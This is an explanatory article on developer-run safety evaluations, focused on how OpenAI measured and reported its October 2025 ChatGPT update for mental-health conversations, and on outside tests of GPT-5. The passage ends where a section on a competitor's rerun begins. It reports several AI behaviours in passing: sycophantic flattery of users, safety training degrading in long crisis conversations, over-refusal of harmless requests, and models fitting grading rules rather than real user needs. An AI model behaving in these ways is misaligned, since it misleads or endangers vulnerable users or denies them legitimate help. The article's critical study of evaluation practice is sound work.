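# Independence and disclosure of the safety evaluations AI developers run to justify model updates

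## What a developer-run safety evaluation is and how it supports an update

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, and replace those models with new versions several times a year. Before a release, the developer normally tests the new version for safety, for example by checking whether it gives instructions for violence, makes up facts, or breaks its rules when a user pressures it. A developer-run evaluation is a test that the company selling the model designs, runs and reports itself. An outside evaluation is a test that someone else runs, even if the developer pays for it, provides access to the model, or reviews the report before publication.

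Companies often justify an update with a version comparison, which scores an older version of a model (the baseline model) and a newer one on the same measure. If the newer version scores lower on safety than the baseline model, the change is a decline, which company reports often call a regression. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that, of nine companies that sell access to their own models, seven publish numerical safety results and six publish comparisons between versions. One person did the scoring for the study, though a co-author then audited the evidence behind it.

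### The steps of one evaluation

Suppose a company wants to replace version 3 of its chat assistant with version 4, and its staff worry about users who ask whether they can stop taking a prescribed medicine. They start by writing a policy that defines a reply as unsafe if it encourages the user to stop without talking to a doctor. The company alone decides how to treat less clear cases, such as a reply that lists the withdrawal symptoms and takes no position. It may also train version 4 on the same policy. This is legitimate, since the model is supposed to follow the policy, but the score then measures agreement with the company's rules rather than harm to users. Companies post general usage policies, but Abraham and Bucknall found no company that ties a policy text to a particular version of a model, so outsiders can't easily tell which rules applied on the day of the test.

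Next, the staff choose the conversations. They can write them by hand, have a model generate them, draw a random sample from real use, or build a selected test set, meaning a set of cases on which earlier models had failed. A model tends to score low on a selected test set built from its own failures. In OpenAI's (2025) report on GPT-4.5, o3-mini avoided unsafe replies only 26% of the time on a set of hostile prompts that the company had built against it, while GPT-4o managed 50% and o1 managed 63%. OpenAI called the low figure "not unexpected" because of how the set was built. The effect isn't automatic, since deep research scored 67% on a different set that OpenAI had made for it, one point behind the best model in the comparison. Outsiders generally see a name for the test set and a sentence or two about its origin. When real users wrote the conversations, privacy usually stops the company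 from sharing them.

Both versions then answer. The developer picks the baseline model and the settings, such as how long each version may reason and which filters are used with it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), written with outside evaluators in mind, advises keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed in a controlled comparison and specifying the system under test. Developers' own reports often don't specify the system precisely. A product name like "GPT-5" can cover several snapshots, which are dated versions of a model, such as GPT-5 of 15 August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI reported GPT-5's safety results under the labels "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" without saying which snapshots these were. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic named the snapshot it had tested, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that customers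 get the model the company evaluated.

A test can run to many thousands of replies, so most of the marking is done by an automated grader, a language model that receives the written policy and a reply and returns a verdict. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two downloadable models that label content under whatever policy the user supplies. Human graders are slower and cost more, and developers tend to use them to check the automated grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 75% agreement between the company's grader for factual errors and human reviewers. Staff then looked through the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. That may well be right, but the people who settled the disagreements worked for the developer. Factual errors are also fairly easy to grade, because a reviewer can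 look up the facts. It is harder to judge whether a reply to a frightened patient is good enough.

Grading mistakes distort a version comparison most when they affect one version more than the other, for instance if the grader gives credit for a stock phrase that only version 4 has learned to add. A grader may also favour its maker's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies, and warned that it might be "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed when they used a different grader, but that grader was also an OpenAI model, so the result can't rule out a bias that the two share.

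The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the percentage of replies that are acceptable. A model that refuses every request would score 100%, so OpenAI also measures how often a model complies with harmless requests. OpenAI reported that, on prompts combining text and images, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output 99% of the time but complied with only 31% of the harmless requests.

Managers then use the scores to decide whether to release the model, and outsiders see less of this step than of any other. OpenAI writes in its *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page of results meant to be updated between releases, that it uses the tests as "one part of our decision making" and that it shares a subset of them. For GPT-4.5, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of the dangerous-capability tests and rated the model medium risk. OpenAI published that rating but listed no pass mark beside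 the ordinary content scores, so a reader can't tell how low a score would have had to be to delay the launch.

Developers usually publish the results of a model's safety tests in a system card, a document issued when the model is released. An addendum updates the card for a later version. System cards descend from the "model card" that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and they have no fixed template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The largest developers write far more, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is over two hundred pages long. The developer still decides which tests to include and how to explain poor results.

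### Fixed test sets and live traffic

The medicine test is an offline evaluation, in which both versions answer a fixed set of prepared conversations outside live use. A production measurement estimates how often a model fails in real users' conversations, and normally only the developer can make one. OpenAI reported both kinds for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. On the offline test, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early live trials comparing the new model with GPT-4o, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the offline test was a decent guide to real use in this case.

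A developer's safety evaluation can fail to predict how an update will change a model's behavior in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, examined types of disallowed content whose frequency in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases in the GPT-5 series. It tested whether the company's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had earlier led a model to misbehave, had predicted the direction of each change. They were right in 7 of 13 cases, about the rate expected by chance. An alternative method, deployment simulation, was right in 12. In this method, the researchers took a sample of ordinary recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement.

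This result matters for published version comparisons because OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts for system cards and launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Thirteen cases is a small number, and the researchers were testing their own method against the old one, though they had no obvious motive to make their employer's existing tests look weak. Developers still need selected test sets to probe rare, severe failures, and OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

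Production measurements have problems too, including their reliance on the same automated graders. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, perhaps partly because OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions during that time. A company that compares one week before an update with one week after it could easily mistake this drift for an improvement from the update.

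Outsiders can try to approximate these evaluations with public data. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting failure rates were within roughly a factor of three of the real ones on average, with much larger errors for failures tied to tool use and long tasks. Estimates this rough can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are far too coarse to check a company's claim that an update halved a failure rate.

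### Independence, disclosure and publication norms

Critics of developer-run evaluations tend to run several complaints together. Independence concerns who designs the test, who runs it, who pays for it and who can publish it. In a keynote that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the organisation Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, trace the problem to incentives: the firm that wants to ship quickly also has to judge whether shipping is safe, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, choose their own measures and observe a cooling-off period when they move to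 or from a developer. (Several of the authors work at organisations that test AI models and might gain from a bigger market for audits.)

An evaluation can be independent in some respects and not in others. Suppose an outside laboratory runs the medicine test for a fee, on conversations that the company picked, under a contract that lets the company block publication. This is an outside evaluation, but running the test is about the only independent part. A fully independent test can also be worse, because the developer holds the production data. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often lack the access needed to assess the risk.

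Disclosure concerns what a company reports, to whom and when. It is separate from independence, since a company can publish every detail of a test conducted without outside involvement, or commission an independent test and show the result only to a regulator. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), proposes maximum transparency as the default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. However, companies' terms of service may not allow outsiders to repeat an evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language that could cover it.

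Publication norms such as peer review, statements of interest and shared data help readers trust research they did not observe. A developer, by contrast, posts a system card on its own website without needing an outside referee's approval. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work on AI evaluation reports and found recurring problems with reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Companies can choose to follow stricter norms. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their main predictions before they looked at the production results. They report that one hypothesis failed: across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, their method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. OpenAI's shorter account of the study for general readers omits that result from its text, so only readers of the technical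 paper learn about it.

### Two ways a poor result enters the case for an update

A developer can support an update by showing that the old model did poorly on a safety evaluation and the new one did better. Suppose the invented company reports that version 3 gave a safe reply in 400 of 1,000 conversations about medicines and version 4 did so in 900, and concludes that everyone should move to version 4. OpenAI's October 2025 update of ChatGPT followed this pattern, with the old model scoring 27% and the new one 92%. The strength of such evidence depends on where the conversations came from.

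Suppose version 3 answered 100,000 conversations about medicines and failed in 1% of them, and the company built its test from those 1,000 failures. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so when version 3 takes the test it fails in only 600 of the 1,000 conversations and scores 40%. Version 4 also fails in 1% of the 100,000 conversations, but they are mostly different ones, with 100 inside the test set and 900 outside it, so it scores 90%. The company publishes a rise from 40% to 90%, although users are as likely as before to get a bad answer. A real improvement could produce the same two scores, so it would take a random sample of conversations to tell whether version 4 is safer.

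The new model can also score worse than the old one. For example, on a different test of 1,000 conversations, version 3 might reply safely in 970 and version 4 in 955. The company might publish the decline and still release version 4, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. It might argue that version 4 is better at other things, that filters will catch the bad replies, or that a fix is coming. It might also attribute the decline to chance or call the failures mild. OpenAI gave both explanations for declines in its GPT-5 card.

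Outsiders can only partly check the claim that the decline was due to chance. If the two scores came from separate samples of conversations, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 or more failures in about 8% of such tests, so the decline is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. The same percentages would be significant with 4,000 conversations, so the developer's choice of sample size affects whether it can attribute a decline to noise. But both versions answered the same conversations, so the result also depends on how much their failures overlap. If version 4 failed in all 30 conversations where version 3 had failed and in 15 more, the probability of a gap that large by chance is about 1 in 16,000. If none of the failures overlap, it is roughly 8%. The company can check the overlap in its results for each conversation, but a reader who has only the two scores, 97.0% and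 95.5%, cannot. The claim that the 45 failures were mild is even harder to check, because it rests on company staff reading replies that nobody else can see.

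## OpenAI's October 2025 update: the old model scored 27%, the new one 92%

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, the GPT-5 snapshot of 15 August, with a version trained to respond better to users in mental distress. It published its evidence more than three weeks later, on 27 October, in a blog post for general readers, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and a three-page supplement with the detailed scores, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's main claim is that the update reduced replies that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80%.

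The update concerned three categories of conversation: mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The mental health category covers users who show signs of psychosis, mania or isolated delusions, and the self-harm category includes suicide. Emotional reliance means an attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. For each category, OpenAI wrote a guide, which it calls a taxonomy, to what the conversations look like and how the model should reply. For example, when a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model should take his distress seriously but tell him that no aircraft can do that. OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance.

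The company compared old and new models in three ways. An automated grader scored both versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. Staff used real traffic to estimate how much less often ChatGPT now failed. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies from the new version and from GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT.

| Category | Automated score, August version to October version | Fall in failure rate that this implies | Production estimate: fall in failure rate since the August version | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
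|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

The implied falls are measured relative to the old model's failure rate. On mental health, that rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 65 points, or 89%. The three values of n add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800 model responses" that OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed, so n is probably the number of responses.

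The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every category, although their baseline should have made it the largest. They compared the October version with GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's account was worse than the August version. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that GPT-5 had reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gives 100 poor replies, the August version would give fewer than 75, and the clinicians' 39% reduction leaves 61 for the October version. Going from 75 to 61 is a fall of only 19%. This calculation combines measurements on different conversations, so 19% is not an estimate of what the update achieved, but it is far below the 65% and 89% in the table.

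One possible reason for the gap is that the clinicians saw harder conversations. Another is that they applied professional judgment, while the automated grader checked replies against the taxonomies that OpenAI had also used in training. If so, the model may have learned to satisfy the taxonomies better than it learned to satisfy clinicians. The newsletter column Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* took the clinicians' results as a sign that the company "still has a ways to go". (Its writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.)

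### The scores that fell

The addendum covers more than the three headline categories. The new model scored higher than the old one in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content. In the other, extremism, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The new model also did better on all four tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. On prompts that combine text and images, scores fell slightly in two of six categories, from 0.990 to 0.986 for illicit content and from 1.000 to 0.995 for attack planning.

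The new version also made more factual mistakes. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, its hallucination rate (how often it made up an answer) rose from 0.49 to 0.52, and its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44. OpenAI does not comment on any of these declines in the addendum and leaves them out of the blog post.

It is hard to tell whether the extremism result reflects a real change. The difference is eight more failures per 1,000 replies, which could easily be chance, and OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations the test contains. SimpleQA's number of questions is public, so the role of chance can be estimated. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, chance would produce a three-point gap less than 1% of the time. The scores are rounded, however, so the actual gap could be as small as two points, which chance would produce about 7% of the time. SimpleQA also has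 an advantage over the headline tests in how its questions were chosen. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that they chose questions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Neither version of GPT-5 was used in the selection, so there is no reason to expect the test to favour one over the other.

The addendum and the blog post report different self-harm results. The rise from 77% to 91% appears only in the post. The addendum lists two other self-harm tests, one on users' stated intent, which rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and one on requests for instructions, which rose from 0.805 to 0.890. Both earlier scores are above 0.77, so the post's figure can't be their average and must come from a different test or scoring method. The failure rates in the addendum fell by 47% and 44%, less than the 61% calculated from the post's figures. A journalist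 who quoted only the post would therefore give a more favourable account of the update.

### How a selected test set distorts the comparison

OpenAI had a practical reason to use selected test sets. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. The company instead chose conversations likely to draw a bad reply, and built the two new tests, on mental health and emotional reliance, around cases its "existing models" had handled poorly. It warns in both documents that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

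Some reporters missed the warning. In *ChatGPT*, the German technology site heise applied the 27% and 92% to real users' conversations, as though the August version had mishandled nearly three-quarters of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* repeated the scores without mentioning how OpenAI had picked the cases. Even readers who heed the warning learn only that both scores are lower than they would be in real use. OpenAI doesn't discuss how selection can also make a new model look safer when it is only as safe as the old one, as the invented medicine test illustrated.

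The medicine example mixed persistent failures with chance ones, which have different effects. Suppose first that two models, A and B, answer the same 10,000 conversations, and each fails on the same 1,000 every time, with 400 failures shared between them. A company builds a test from A's 1,000 failures. A fails every item and scores 0%. B fails only the 400 shared conversations and scores 60%, although the two models are equally safe. If the company had built the test from B's failures, A would have scored 60% and B 0%.

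Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect in the language models of the time. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the questions it found easy from four public test sets, then ran all 18 on what remained. The harder sets generally lowered every model's score, but the selecting model's score fell disproportionately. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, models dropped several places in the ranking on sets they had filtered themselves, and none rose. The researchers advise against using the selecting model to measure how hard such a test is. Their study included only two datasets that people had written by hand to defeat a particular model. Its tasks, classifying sentences and answering multiple-choice questions, also differ from counselling a distressed user,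 though the mechanism doesn't depend on the task.

Chance can produce a second distortion. Suppose instead that A fails at random 10% of the time, and the company builds its test from the failures in a single run. When the company runs A again on that test, A scores about 90%. If the company counted the original failures as A's first score, it would report a rise from 0% to 90% even though A hadn't changed.

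OpenAI avoided this second mistake. It notes in the addendum that the two new tests didn't exist when it launched the August version, and that it ran them on that version retrospectively. Both versions therefore gave fresh replies to a finished test. If the August version had once failed a conversation by chance, it could pass on the rerun, under the same conditions as the October version. However, a rerun doesn't correct for persistent failures, so A in the first example would still score 0% every time.

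For each conversation, let p be the probability that the old version fails and q the probability that the new one does. A test built from the old version's failures includes each conversation with probability proportional to p. If the old version is rerun on this test, its expected failure rate is the sum of p² divided by the sum of p. The new version's is the sum of p × q divided by the sum of p. If p and q are 10% for every conversation, both rates are 10% and the comparison is fair. If the old version is weak on some conversations and the new one on others, the old version does worse on the test even when p and q have the same average.

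It would be surprising if selection accounted for the whole rise from 27% to 92%. If the October version were no safer overall, it would have to succeed on almost everything the August version got wrong and fail about as often on conversations the August version handled well. Two versions of GPT-5 probably share more weaknesses than that. The production estimates and the clinicians' ratings also point to an improvement. A more plausible worry is that OpenAI fixed the failures it had found and made less progress on those it hadn't, in which case the gain for users would be smaller than the gain on the test.

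The older self-harm tests in the addendum give some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI already had them when it launched the August version, so it presumably built them from earlier models' failures, and they should be less biased against that version. Failures fell by a little under half on those tests and by 90% or more on the two new ones. Part of that difference could be real, because OpenAI says earlier work had already addressed suicide, so it may have worked harder on mental health and emotional reliance this time.

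OpenAI doesn't name the "existing models" whose failures it collected. If most of the cases came from GPT-4o, the test was less biased against the August version than if they came from the August version itself. The company could largely settle the question by building a second test from the October version's failures and running the August version on it. In the example of A and B, this test would show that the two models were equally safe.

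### What outsiders can and can't check

Readers can see these problems because OpenAI disclosed more than it had to. It stated that it had selected hard cases, named the baseline snapshot, and published results that looked bad. It also reported that clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies. But it gave no information on several other points.

OpenAI has not published the test conversations, which it describes as evaluations that it uses internally. It has published other tests, including the SimpleQA questions and HealthBench, its test of conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria for HealthBench, and its public material includes a subset of 1,000 examples chosen because leading models did badly on them. Most HealthBench conversations are synthetic, so privacy alone wouldn't stop OpenAI from releasing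 something similar for psychosis or suicide. Developers can train on a public test, and the self-harm items might contain dangerous detail, but OpenAI could avoid both problems by showing the items to a few outside researchers under confidentiality.

The training conversations may also have resembled the test conversations. Both sets followed the same taxonomies, and they might have come from the same pool of known failures. If near-copies of the test items appeared in training, a problem called data leakage, the model could score 92% without handling unfamiliar conversations much better. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper about false improvements in model updates, lists data leakage alongside another problem, in which a developer trains several candidates, keeps the one that scores best, and reports its score as the gain. Because the best score is partly luck, it is on average higher than the same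 model would get on new data. OpenAI doesn't say how many candidates it tried or whether it used these tests to choose between them.

OpenAI already had clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 replies, so it could easily have run its automated grader on the same replies and published how often the grader agreed with the clinicians. It published such a figure for its factual-error grader in the original GPT-5 system card, but neither October document contains one for mental health. Without it, readers can't tell whether a score of 92% means that a psychiatrist would approve of 92% of the replies or 75%.

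The company also left out confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true values probably lie. Nobody can reconstruct them for the clinicians' ratings, because OpenAI published only the percentage falls, not the underlying rates. The intervals can only be illustrated by assuming that the clinicians rated equal numbers of mental health replies from each model, as separate samples. If they objected to half of GPT-4o's replies, the 95% interval around the 39% fall would run from about 26% to 50%. If they objected to only a fifth, it would run from about 13% to 57%. Either way, the improvement is real, but its size is quite uncertain.

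The missing rates also affect how to interpret the agreement figures, because two raters sorting replies into desirable and undesirable will agree on some by chance. If each rejects half of the replies, chance agreement is 50%, and agreement of 71–77% is about 42–54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each rejects only a fifth, chance agreement is 68%, and the same figures are 9–28% of the way. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of hard cases, since Phang and colleagues found that their filter tended to keep the questions on which human annotators had disagreed most.

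OpenAI describes the clinicians who graded the replies as independent. They came from its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists that it assembled to inform its own research. More than 170 of them worked on this project, writing ideal replies, analysing the model's behaviour, rating replies or advising on the general approach, and some did more than one of these. OpenAI doesn't say whether the people who rated the new model had also helped define what a good reply was, whether they knew which model had written each reply, or whether it paid them. Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), complained that it was unclear how independent the clinicians were and whether they could change anything when their advice conflicted with revenue. They also suspected that OpenAI had brought in the clinicians only to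 evaluate the finished model. OpenAI's post says that clinicians also wrote ideal replies, which contradicts this suspicion but makes them less independent as judges.

### The production estimates

The production estimates come from real traffic, so they avoid the problem of the selected test set, but they have other weaknesses. To measure how often ChatGPT fails in conversations about psychosis, OpenAI first has to find those conversations. The company compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

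Suppose 100 of a million messages really indicate psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 1,000 messages, so more than nine in ten flagged messages are false alarms. If the old model gave a bad reply to 30 of the 90 real cases and the new one to 10, failures fell by 67%. OpenAI's staff would find the same 67% fall in the failure rate across all flagged messages, provided that the detector didn't change and both models handled the false alarms well. But if they improved the detector between the two measurements, and it now raised only 500 false alarms, the fall would appear to be 38%. If it raised 2,000, the fall would appear to be 83%.

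OpenAI writes that its taxonomies and methods are still changing, and that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". It doesn't say whether it held the detector fixed between August and October. It also gives no absolute failure rates for real traffic, so readers can't tell whether a 65% reduction means a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The cause of the reduction is also in some doubt. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), posted on 2 September, announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The October post confirms that OpenAI had rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction for self-harm to "additional safeguards and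 the improved model", so the production estimate is not enough to establish that the new model itself was responsible.

### Long conversations

People in a crisis may talk to ChatGPT for hours, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a post on 26 August that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of ChatGPT pointing to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then giving an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. The company said it wrote the post because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

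A test of short exchanges would miss this kind of failure. OpenAI doesn't report how long the conversations in its main October tests were, but it created a separate set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the models were likely to fail. It estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. According to a chart caption in the post, the October version was safer than before when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and its safety held up better as the conversation went on.

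In its text, OpenAI doesn't give the number or length of the conversations or define reliability. The 95% figure is impressive for hard cases if it means that 95% of the conversations contained no unsafe replies, but poor if it means that 95% of individual replies were safe. In the second case, if failures were independent, a user who received 50 replies would have only an 8% chance of seeing no unsafe ones. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more conversations would be free of them than this calculation suggests, but the two readings would still imply very different levels of safety.

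In February, OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and promised details within weeks. In May, it announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe-response performance in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The work included a new feature called safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant warning signs from one conversation to the next.

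The May figures are difficult to reconcile with the earlier 95%. If OpenAI means that the rate of safe replies rose by half, the rate before the update can't have been above 67%, or the new rate would exceed 100%. If it means that the rate rose by 50 percentage points, the rate before the update was at most 50%. That rate could have been as high as 95% only if OpenAI means that failures fell by half. The company doesn't say which it means and gives no absolute scores. The October claim could still be right, because the May tests used different conversations, picked to show risk emerging gradually. But on either of the first two readings, a later system failed at least a third of the time on a test OpenAI built, after the company had told the public that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations.

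### Adler's demand for proof

The day after the October post, the *New York Times* published an essay by Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI and led its product safety team in 2021. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow adult content on ChatGPT. Adler doubted that the problems were fixed and argued that people deserved more than a company's word. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes him as writing that if OpenAI had good reason to think it was ready to bring back erotica, it "should show its work".

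Adler called the October figures a "great first step" but complained that OpenAI had published the prevalence of suicidal planning and psychosis among its users "without comparison to rates from the past few months". OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A single estimate can't show whether the rates were rising or falling, or whether they had jumped when OpenAI released a particular model.

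OpenAI's caveats partly answer him. The conversations are so rare that small changes in the detector could move the estimates a lot, so a chart that combined old and new methods might show a trend that didn't exist. But the company could run its current detector on a sample of conversations from earlier months, as far as its privacy rules allow, much as it ran its new tests on an old model. It must also have had an earlier failure rate to calculate a 65% reduction, and it could have published that rate with a warning about its uncertainty, as it did with the prevalence figures.

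The caveats don't address Adler's broader point about who decides what to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post by Adler, which said that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". The declines in the addendum are a small counterexample, although OpenAI kept them out of the document most people would read. The company also had strong reasons to want a good result. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were suing it, attorneys general from 44 states had written to leading AI executives about harm to children, and Altman wanted to loosen the restrictions on adult content. By February 2026, a California court had coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding.

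The former officials at Georgetown Law wanted regular measurements with consistent criteria instead of occasional blog posts based on "self-selected metrics". Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year. OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard tests for future models, which gives outsiders a series of offline scores to follow. But its mental health posts of February and May 2026 included no new estimate of how many users were in distress and no new failure rate from real conversations.

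## Outside tests of the same models, and who ran them

Thirteen days before OpenAI published its October figures, an outside group reported that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o, the model it had replaced. In 2026, three more outside groups published papers on their tests of GPT-5: a company that sells a competing chatbot, psychiatrists at universities and Microsoft, and a mental health care provider. None of the four groups was testing its own version of GPT-5, but each had its own interests.

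### CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit funded by donations, put the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Its researchers counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. CCDH published the results itself on 14 October 2025, without a journal's peer review. It sells no chatbot, but it campaigns for tighter regulation of online platforms. Its statement urged EU regulators to intervene under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

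The harmful share of answers was 52.5% for GPT-5 and 43.3% for GPT-4o, a gap of about 9 points that is not statistically significant. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.525 × 0.475 + 0.433 × 0.567) ÷ 120, or 6.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +22 points, so GPT-5 could be much worse than GPT-4o or slightly better. Reporters nevertheless treated the result as settled. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* opened with "It's official", and MLex wrote of "significantly more harmful responses".

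Both models answered the same prompts, though, so the probability of a gap this large by chance also depends on how many failures they shared, as in the invented medicine test. It is about 1 in 1,000 if GPT-5 failed on all 52 of the prompts that GPT-4o failed on and 11 more, and about 35% if the two models never failed on the same prompt. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if GPT-5 failed on at least 45 of GPT-4o's 52. The totals don't show the overlap, but a list of the verdicts on each prompt would.

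The 120 prompts may also be less varied than they appear. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reused CCDH's prompts and describe 30 of them, ten on each of three subjects. They asked each one plainly, then claimed the answer was for a presentation. If CCDH reached 120 by repeating or rewording a smaller set of questions, its results are a weaker guide to how the models handle other questions.

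CCDH's explanation, according to MLex, was that GPT-5's "safe-completion" training prevented unsafe answers less well than the older approach of refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the method as a way to make the model as helpful as possible within safety limits. It is meant for ambiguous questions, such as one about igniting fireworks, which might come from a student or from someone building a bomb. A model trained this way could plausibly sometimes give too much detail where an older one would have refused. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. Testing the explanation would require training the same model both ways, which only OpenAI could do.

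Landymore reports that OpenAI made two objections. First, CCDH had used the API, which programmers use to send prompts to a model, rather than the ChatGPT app, which has additional safeguards. Second, CCDH had tested a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had since replaced.

The first objection is fair for absolute rates. ChatGPT can reroute a sensitive conversation to another model or display a crisis hotline, so the API results don't show how often a user of the app would have received a harmful answer, and they can't support MLex's version of the finding, which was about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". The comparison between the models is harder to dismiss, because the app's safeguards would reverse it only if they caught more of GPT-5's bad answers than of GPT-4o's. Other companies also build products on the API, and their users don't get ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI's own figures, a rise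 from 27% to 92%, also came from an offline test.

OpenAI's second objection was right about the dates, since it had replaced the August version on 3 October. But that version had been the public's default until eleven days before the report, so the finding still concerned a product that people had used. When the report came out on 14 October, OpenAI also hadn't yet published its evidence that the replacement was better. That evidence later implied that the August version had failed on nearly a quarter of OpenAI's own difficult self-harm cases. OpenAI could have given a much stronger reply by running CCDH's prompts on the new version and publishing the score.

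### A competitor reruns the prompts

In January 2026 Stamatis and colleagues reported testing GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with CCDH's prompts. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and the paper compares Ash with OpenAI's models. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University. The paper is a preprint, posted before peer review.

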